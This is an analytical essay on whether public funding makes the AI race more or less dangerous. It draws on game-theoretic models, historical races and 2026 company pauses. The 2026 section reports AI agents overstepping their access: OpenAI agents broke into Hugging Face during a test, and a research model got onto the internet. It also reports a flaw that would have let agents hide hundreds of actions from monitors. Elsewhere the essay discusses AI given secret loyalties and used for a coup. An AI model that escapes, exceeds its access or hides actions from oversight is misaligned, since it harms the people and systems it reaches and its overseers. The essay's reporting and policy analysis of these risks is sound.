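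ε × s × e ÷ µ = ε ÷ n, which gives s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the probability of disaster is 50%. If a government then funds a third team that behaves like the others, all three choose a safety level of 1/3, and the probability rises to 67%.

| Weight of capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Disaster with two teams | Disaster with three teams |
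|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% |

A government might hope its own team would make the race friendlier. With three teams, enmity among all of them would have to fall from 1 to 2/3 to keep the risk at 50%.

These percentages aren't forecasts. The model leaves out money, computing power, time and harm to anyone outside the teams. Each team chooses once and can't react to the others, and the model assumes that all teams have the same enmity and the same odds of being capable. A public project that was weaker or more cautious than the companies wouldn't fit these assumptions.

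Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race can be more dangerous when each team knows its own capability. With µ and e equal to 1, this knowledge raises the risk from 50% to 67% for two teams and from 67% to 75% for three. When teams have this knowledge and µ is large, an extra team can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat several others. At µ = 10, a third team reduces the risk from an already low 1.3% to 0.7%.

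If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins. It lowers its safety just enough to stop the runner-up from overtaking it, so its safety level equals the gap in capability between the two teams divided by e. If the leader has a capability of 0.9, the runner-up has 0.5, and e is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which gives it a score of 0.5. The runner-up could match that score only by dropping every precaution. At the leader's safety level of 0.4, the probability of disaster is 60%.

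### Five uses of public money

With public capabilities, we can change one team at a time and see what each kind of spending does.

| What the public money does | Capabilities afterwards | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 and 0.5 | 60% |
| Replaces the rivals with one project | 0.9 | 0% |
| Adds a weak competitor | 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 | 60% |
| Adds a strong competitor | 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 | 80% |
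| Subsidises both teams equally | 1.0 and 0.6 | 60% |
| Widens the leader's margin | 1.0 and 0.5 | 50% |
| Pays for safety research that halves the danger | 0.9 and 0.5 | 30% |

**Replacing the rivals** with a single project looks best because it would leave no domestic competitors to race against. But the government would also have to buy, merge or ban the existing companies, and it can't do any of this to developers in a rival country.

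Adding a competitor has no effect on the race if the newcomer is weak, because the leader worries only about the runner-up. Most of today's public computing systems would make weak competitors. A public project close to the frontier would make the race more dangerous, and one that led by a very small margin would make it more dangerous still.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar result with a more detailed model, in which developers divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. He took the 75% from another group's worked example and fitted the model to it, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact numbers.

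However, a public competitor might behave differently from a company. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that adding competitors makes development faster and less safe, but they conclude that "cautious public entry" can improve welfare in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, a government project designed for safety could encourage private rivals to be more careful. In the paper's model, companies slow down when one of them convincingly commits to safer development. The public project would therefore have to stay cautious even when it was losing. If its funders demanded that it catch up, it would have the same effect as the third team in Armstrong's race.

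**Subsidising everyone** leaves the gap unchanged, so it makes no difference in Armstrong's model. Tax breaks and cheap electricity for all data centres are subsidies of this kind. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study them more directly. Each developer in their model buys computing power and splits it between performance and safety. If every developer doubles both, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by:

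2^(α − θ × β)

Here α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing power, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer starts with an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster (odds of 4 to 1). Doubling its computing power lowers that chance to about 77% if θ is 1.5, but raises it to about 83% if θ is 0.5. Cheaper computing power therefore increases the risk of disaster if powerful systems are much harder to make safe, and otherwise reduces it.

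Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but raises the risk only when there are more than a certain number of companies. With fewer companies, each puts enough of the extra resources into safety to reduce the risk. Above that number, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a company that stopped would lose its chance of winning and still suffer from a rival's disaster.

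Widening the leader's margin reduces the risk in Armstrong's model, but Jensen and colleagues warn that a small subsidy can increase it. The subsidised developer may spend much of the money on performance, while its rivals neglect safety to keep up. A very large subsidy works better because the rivals can no longer compete, and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. This result assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that also valued having a more powerful system, or having it sooner, would still have a reason to rush. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by solving many numerical examples, so the claims may not hold in every case.

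A government can target the wrong gap between AI developers. Subsidizing the leading American company may increase its lead over Chinese developers, while subsidizing the second-placed American company brings it closer to the American leader. If the Chinese government responds with its own subsidy, the gap between the two countries may not change.

**Funding safety research** makes the same safety effort more effective, but developers may respond by moving faster. In Gan's scenario, making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the laboratories didn't change their pace. But they increase the share of computing power devoted to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66% and about a quarter of the benefit is lost. The remaining gain is still substantial, so the laboratories' response is a reason to combine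 safety funding with limits on speed rather than to stop the funding.

Public money could also pay for verification of what developers are doing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any time. If the companies move ahead of what safety research can handle, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. They race when the danger is low, but when it is high they can keep to a safe pace without government intervention, because each has too much to lose. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but it doesn't rule out racing. Restraint is harder if a company can hide its progress for a long time before its rival can respond.

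This seems to contradict Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous, but Armstrong's teams choose their safety levels only once, so a team that learns its rivals are close can respond only by choosing a lower level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company can watch the other and start racing if it does, so hiding progress makes cheating more attractive. Public testing should therefore help most when developers are trying to keep an agreement. It may become less stabilising near the end of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that verification slows development at first but creates instability in the final stage, when a developer might break out and try to win.

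### A single Western project

The most ambitious use of public money would be a single centralised project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare this with several competing projects in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They describe their work as a rough research note, and mainly conclude that nobody should be confident centralisation would be good.

A single project would reduce rivalry between Western developers, but perhaps by less than it seems. Teams inside the project might still race each other, for example to have their design chosen. Competition also has some safety benefits that a merger would remove. Companies have reasons to look for faults in their rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Customers may prefer safer products, if they can tell which are safer.

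Governments could also reduce the rivalry through regulation. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that several companies could continue, but would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. A single project should therefore be compared with well-regulated companies, although Hadshar and Davidson concede that good regulation may be very hard to achieve in such a new field.

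The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and would reach AGI in three years. If pooling their computing power got them there six months sooner, their lead would grow to a year. They could then pause for several months at the most dangerous point, between human-level AI and superintelligence, and still finish first.

If an American project pooled the country's computing power, China might pool its own in response. If both countries gained six months, the American lead would go back to six months, and everyone would have half a year less to prepare. China might also try to slow the American project, perhaps by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could slow the project too, and fewer competitors could produce fewer new ideas.

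The United States might not use a longer lead to pause, because pausing would be politically harder for a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that the project set clear levels of risk at which work must stop, and that both technical staff and leaders be able to order an emergency pause. It also proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of new models. These rules would make it easier to stop, but politicians who wanted to win could still change them.

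Theft could also shorten the lead. A centralised project would probably have better security than separate companies, but it would be a more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson think the US government could instead secure several companies or require them to secure themselves.

Their greatest worry is the concentration of power. With several developers, experts at rival companies can recognise and expose wrongdoing, and each company has to sell its best systems to keep up. A single project could keep its most powerful AI for itself and the government. It might also be easier to give that project's AI a secret loyalty to a small group, because fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice. In the worst case, the group could use the AI to stage a coup and set up a permanent dictatorship.

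A government could reduce the danger by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and by banning the project by law from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But a company with competitors shares its best models because it would otherwise lose customers. A monopoly would share them only because a policy required it to, and it might later have the power to ignore that policy. For this reason, Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralisation would probably do more harm than good.

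That guess depends partly on how they weigh different dangers. They see a less than 10% chance that AI with the wrong goals causes a catastrophe, which is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50% might accept more risk of dictatorship to reduce it. Their guess would also change if China had too little computing power to respond, or if regulation couldn't slow the Western companies.

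They also reject the argument that rising costs will lead to a single project anyway. Suppose AGI costs $100 billion to develop and earns $250 billion. Two developers that split the revenue would each earn $125 billion, enough to cover the $100 billion each had spent. High costs would reduce the number of developers, but not to one unless the market were too small for a second.

### Would a government take more care than a company?

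The best argument for public control of a race is that governments have more to lose from a disaster than companies do. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a model a month early, but the early release adds one percentage point to the probability of a disaster that would destroy the company and cost the public $20 trillion. The company's expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so releasing early is profitable. A government that counted everyone's losses would put the expected loss at 1% of $21 trillion, or $210 billion, and wait.

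Economists say that such a government internalises the risk, meaning that it takes into account all the danger it creates. In Gan's model, each of the three laboratories takes into account only a third of the danger its speed creates, because the other two bear the rest.

| Gan's scenario with three laboratories | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| They race for their own profit | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger it creates, but they still compete | 33% |
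| Each counts a third of the danger, but arriving first brings no advantage | 12% |
| One rule sets the pace for all of them | 6% |

The second row most closely resembles a race between public projects that take the danger seriously but still want to win. The risk there falls by more than half, but by less than when arriving first brings no advantage. Even a common rule leaves out harm to people outside the industry, which a government should also count. Fudenberg and Koh likewise expect restraint to be easier to sustain if developers consider losses to society.

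Supporters of public control also argue that a government can wait because it has no investors who want their money back. This advantage is probably small. In Gan's scenario, a racing laboratory accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the danger, measured as cumulative hazard, by about 8.3%. If the laboratories didn't mind waiting for their profits, the figure would still be 7.5%. They hurry mainly to beat each other, and a patient government might want to win just as much.

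Governments may want to win even more than companies do. In the example of the $1 trillion company, suppose officials believe that a month's delay raises a hostile state's chance of reaching AGI first by 5 percentage points, and that preventing that is worth $5 trillion. The expected cost of waiting is then $250 billion, so the government releases the model after all. In Armstrong's terms, public control may make developers value safety more, but it may also raise enmity (e). This is partly why Belfield ranks a national project worst for harmful racing.

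A careful government also can't slow a race as much by controlling one developer as by regulating all of them. In Gan's model, when one of the three laboratories slows to the pace set by a common rule, the other two cut the share of their computing power that goes into capability research from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is just over a quarter of the reduction a common rule would bring. A government that bought one company would still need to regulate the other domestic developers, and it couldn't control foreign ones.

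Jensen and colleagues found many cases where subsidising the developer less worried about disaster was safer than subsidising its more worried rival. The more worried developer keeps up its precautions even when it falls behind, while the other cuts corners under pressure and cuts fewer once it is ahead. In such cases, a subsidy for a cautious public project could push less cautious companies to take more risks.

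Governments don't always act in the public interest, either. Officials may not understand the risks, and a president facing an election may prefer a quick success to a safe one. The US government also has strong reasons to prevent a disaster that would kill Americans, but weaker reasons to prevent harm that falls mainly on other countries.

A government can make companies take more account of public harm without owning them. It can set a common pace, or make developers pay for the damage they cause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that liability could help prevent even disasters that would leave nobody alive to sue, since the failures that might destroy humanity could also cause smaller disasters. A company can't know in advance which it will get, so the fear of paying for a smaller disaster could stop it from releasing a system that might cause a much larger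 one.

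## Evidence from past and present races

The models in the previous section predict how developers might respond to public money. To test these predictions, we would need a case in which someone moved faster or took less care after a government spent money, and good reason to think they wouldn't have done so otherwise. Suppose a government announces a $10 billion AI laboratory, and a company then tests its next model for one month instead of three. This is evidence only if the company would otherwise have tested for three months. It might have shortened testing because it was short of cash or worried about another company's release.

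No study seems to have measured this effect for AI. There are few frontier developers, they rarely publish their planned schedules and tests, and most public projects have been too small to worry them. The evidence therefore comes from older races in other fields and from the events of 2025 and 2026, when companies and governments talked unusually openly about speed.

### The Human Genome Project and Celera

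The closest case of a public programme racing a company is the Human Genome Project, which the US government began in 1990. It aimed to read the three billion chemical letters of human DNA by 2005, at a cost of about $3 billion. Laboratories in several other countries joined, and anyone could use the results for free.

In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a rival company, later called Celera, that would sequence the human genome by 2001 for a fraction of the public project's cost. The public laboratories first worked out where large pieces of DNA belonged and then read each piece. Venter planned to break up the whole genome at once and have computers put the fragments in order. Celera planned to earn money by selling access to its database.

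Scientists on the public side said Celera's effort was no challenge to them. They argued that Celera would produce at best a "rough draft" with many holes, according to The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*. Four months later they announced plans for a draft of their own. *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, by Collins, Patrinos and colleagues, set out the new plan, which also brought the final deadline forward by two years.

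| Public project's plans | Draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 1998 | None planned | 2005 |
| September 1998 | End of 2001 | End of 2003 |
| March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 |
| What happened | June 2000 | April 2003 |

The project produced its early draft by temporarily accepting lower quality. A finished sequence had to have at most one error in 10,000 letters and hardly any gaps. The draft was meant to cover about 90% of the genome, with more errors and far more gaps. The draft published in 2001 had about 150,000 gaps, and the sequence the project described in 2004 had 341.

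It is less certain that Celera caused the change. BioCentury's *Genomic one-upsmanship* (1998) points out that the new dates followed a year and a half of formal review, though their timing suggested a reply to the companies. Sequencing machines were also improving quickly, and Perkin-Elmer sold its newest model to the public laboratories as well as to Celera. Better machines could explain an earlier finish, but they explain the draft less well, because two of the project's leading scientists, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had proposed a faster, rougher sequence in 1994 and their colleagues didn't accept the idea until they had a competitor.

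By early 2000 talks about sharing data had failed, and the two sides were attacking each other in public. President Clinton wanted a truce. Ari Patrinos, who ran the Energy Department's part of the project, invited Venter and Francis Collins, the head of the American public effort, to his house for pizza and beer, and they agreed to share the credit. On 26 June 2000 both men announced their drafts with Clinton at the White House, although neither had a complete genome. But they published in different journals the following February and remained highly critical of each other's methods, according to California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams*. The article also quotes the *New York Times*' judgement that the competition had been "enormously beneficial overall".

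Public money probably sped up Celera too, by giving it free data. The company combined its own fragments with the sequences that the public laboratories posted online, but restricted how others could use its data.

Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured how those restrictions affected later research and product development. For up to two years, Celera held property rights over the genes it had sequenced first, until the public project sequenced them again and made them free to use. Williams compared these genes with others that had been public from the start, and checked whether research on a gene increased once it became free. She counted the diagnostic tests based on each gene and the scientific papers linking it to diseases. Celera's rights reduced this later work by about 20–30%, and the effect lasted well after the rights had ended.

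The public laboratories may have chosen the most promising genes first, which would exaggerate the difference. Williams's comparison of the same gene before and after it became free helps rule this out. Some scientists may have moved to other genes, in which case the loss to genetics as a whole was smaller than 20–30%. Her estimate compares Celera's genes with genes that had always been public. Without Celera, the public project might not have sequenced some of Celera's genes until 2004 or 2005, so her result doesn't show that Celera slowed genetics overall.

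The genome race supports two claims about AI. A public programme that meets a fast competitor may cut its standards to keep up, even if its leaders deny that they are racing. A public programme can also be worth having when it comes second, because its results are open. But a company changed the pace here, so the case is better evidence of how public projects react to private rivals than of how private firms react to public ones. The danger was also very different, because scientists could correct a wrong letter in the draft genome a year later, while nobody can count on correcting a powerful AI system that goes wrong.

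### The bomb after Germany dropped out

The Manhattan Project began as a race with Germany. In November 1944 an American intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. The Germans had given up on a large programme in 1942, but the Americans had continued to race against them.

The Manhattan Project did not slow down after the original reason for the work had gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for that reason at the end of 1944, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, later testified that they had never worked harder than in the period after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Army scheduled the first test for 16 July partly so that President Truman would know the result when he met Stalin at Potsdam. The Army's chief forecaster had warned of thunderstorms, which could have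 washed radioactive dust onto people nearby. The Army waited about an hour and a half for the weather to improve, then went ahead without evacuating or warning the residents, and fallout landed on ranches and small towns.

The project's leaders probably found new reasons to hurry when they lost the original one, rather than continuing to race out of habit. The war with Japan was still killing thousands of people a week, and the Army was planning an invasion for November. A weapon that might end the war sooner was worth hurrying for even with no competitor. Some officials were also already thinking about the Soviet Union. Rotblat recalled many years later that General Groves had said so at dinner in March 1944. A government AI project that began as a race with China could also find new reasons to hurry if its original reason disappeared.

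The Soviet response to the American atomic bomb is the best historical evidence that one state's programme can speed up another's. Soviet spies had reported on the American work for years, but Stalin kept his own project small during the war. Two weeks after Hiroshima he set up a committee with almost unlimited powers to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It took terrible risks to do so, including letting its plutonium plant in the Urals pour radioactive waste into the Techa river, which villagers downstream used for drinking water. The Soviet Union would probably have wanted a bomb eventually, so the American project may have affected only when it built one. Stalin had also known about the American spending long before Hiroshima, but he expanded his project only after the bomb had been shown to work.

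### The race to the moon

In a meeting the White House recorded in November 1962, Kennedy told NASA's head, James Webb, that he wasn't that interested in space and that only the contest with the Soviet Union justified spending so much on Apollo. The Soviet leadership approved its own plan for a moon landing in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy announced his. Each government therefore spent in response to the other, although the Soviet response was slow and split too little money among rival design bureaus.

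The Apollo fire of January 1967 is the usual example of a race that led to deaths. Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch in a sealed capsule full of pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure. The cabin contained nylon netting and other materials that burn fiercely in oxygen. The inner hatch opened inwards, so pressure from the fire held it shut, and even in good conditions the crew needed more than a minute to open it. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as dangerous because the rocket had no fuel in it.

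Haste was only part of the cause. NASA had used pure oxygen on its earlier spacecraft because the equipment was lighter and simpler, and years without a fire had made its engineers too confident. It also lost the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, when it was under pressure to keep to a schedule but was not in a race, which suggests that public programmes can take bad risks even without a rival.

Three months after the Apollo fire, the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in a new spacecraft, Soyuz 1, even though every uncrewed test had gone badly wrong. He died when the parachutes failed. Both state programmes had now had fatal accidents in the same year, although neither had shareholders or customers.

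NASA then flew no astronauts for more than 20 months, which shows that a government can stop during a race. In that time it fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, removed much of the flammable material and mixed nitrogen into the cabin air for launch. It took a large risk again in December 1968, when it sent Apollo 8 around the moon on the first crewed flight of the Saturn V rocket. The lunar lander was behind schedule, and the CIA had warned that the Soviet Union might send cosmonauts around the moon first.

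The two governments also came close to cooperating. Kennedy suggested a joint moon mission to Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, and Khrushchev turned it down. Kennedy proposed it again in a speech to the United Nations in September 1963. Khrushchev's son later said that his father had been ready to accept, but Kennedy was dead within ten weeks of the speech, and Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent. Congress had voted for Apollo as a race, so sharing it was awkward. Cooperation went better where it didn't affect who would reach the moon first. In January 1967, American, Soviet and British representatives signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit.

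### Race language and rival budgets

Governments today often describe AI spending in similar terms. Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission compares its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, and the White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. When Prime Minister Keir Starmer launched Britain's plan in January 2025, he said the country had to move fast to win the global race.

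Governments use the word "race" for very different aims. The American order is about technological dominance. Starmer was mostly talking about jobs, investment and the use of AI in public services. The supercomputer Britain plans for 2030 would have about 0.2% of the projected power of the leading machine, which is too little for a government trying to build the best model. Race language may still matter if it persuades others that the speaker is a threat. In the 1960 election campaign, Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union turned out to have only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States still built about a thousand.

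It is hard to show that governments have raised AI spending in response to one another. The best place to look for evidence is the few weeks around the announcement of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture.

| Date in 2025 | Announcement |
|---|---|
| 17 January | China registers a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan |
| 21 January | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate at the White House, with a goal of $500 billion |
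| 23 January | Bank of China offers AI companies 1 trillion yuan of financing over five years |
| 9 February | France announces €109 billion of AI investment |
| 11 February | The European Commission announces €20 billion for gigafactories |

France's plan has the clearest link to Stargate, because President Macron called it the French equivalent. But most of the money in both plans was private, so this was hardly a case of one government spending in response to another. China's fund came four days before Stargate. Bank of China's plan came two days after it, which is very little time to prepare a five-year programme.

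Another reason for China to spend is that American export rules limit which chips it can buy, so it would want its own chip industry even if the US government spent nothing on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they were still allowed to buy, as they tried to build their own supply (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). American restrictions may have raised Chinese spending more than American subsidies have.

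### Companies that stopped

In 2026 the leading American developers did something that simple models of racing don't predict, and paused some of their own work.

| When | Company | What it stopped | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and the hacking ability of its next model |
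| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model got onto the internet |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment |

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then moved its research to more secure systems, which caused "significant costs and delays", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold for more than two weeks. New monitoring increased the computing power needed for the work it covered by an estimated 20%.

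The second pause ended on 1 October. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and the agents found several previously unknown flaws, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. In a separate review, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found more weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed everything that affected its working safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

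Between these two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which models improve so that work on the risks could keep up, and that commercial incentives could make the risks worse. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed within days and said the cost would be worth it.

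On 30 November Amodei went further and set out principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They include risk assessments before each new training run, compulsory testing, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He also wants to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human help. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The same day, Altman called for limits, which could rise as safety improves, on how much smarter than people an AI system may become (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

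If the six-week delay postpones a release by the same amount, Anthropic would lose between a sixth and a third of its lead over open-weight models, which are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. It will probably lose less than that, because it is continuing smaller experiments during the delay.

There are less flattering explanations for the pauses. OpenAI had lost control of its agents twice in three months, and any company would have paused after that. Strict rules also tend to suit companies that are already ahead and can afford to comply. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, said that evidence and markets should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before Amodei's second essay, so it could easily pay for a delay. But a newly listed company also has shareholders who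 dislike delays, and Anthropic says no incident forced this one. Anthropic's delay is therefore better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses are.

None of this tests the effect of public spending, because government money played almost no part. It weakens the argument that only a state would ever stop, but gives little support to the claim that companies will restrain themselves for long. Amodei himself argues that only a law can make everyone comply.

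The US government took the opposite position. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This fits the view that a government may want to win even more than companies do, but another president might have welcomed the companies' request.

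Senior Chinese figures were no keener to slow down. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong in early December that "development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. But he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. This is close to Amodei's worry about self-improvement, so the two sides may disagree more about who should slow down first than about what is dangerous.

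### The US-China dialogue

The two governments have meanwhile started to talk about AI. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed it alongside trade in September, shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. At the end of the visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

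The channel is meant for cases like the Hugging Face break-in. If American AI agents accidentally entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing could mistake the accident for an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says that to prevent this, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. The governments have not publicly defined an incident or said who will answer the calls.

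On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week and agreed, by Bessent's account, that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), but it is unclear whether it took place. In early December the Free Press Journal described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as uncertain, and Bessent and He do not seem to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

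Experts disagree about how the American lead in AI affects US-China safety talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to approve the talks, though he considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for now (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. If both are right, a large public programme in either country could help or hurt the talks, depending on whether the other side still believed it could catch up.

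So far the dialogue covers accidents, testing and military control, and neither government has offered to spend less or train models more slowly. The space race suggests that such a limited dialogue can still be useful. The Outer Space Treaty didn't slow either moon programme, but it kept one dangerous kind of competition out of the race.
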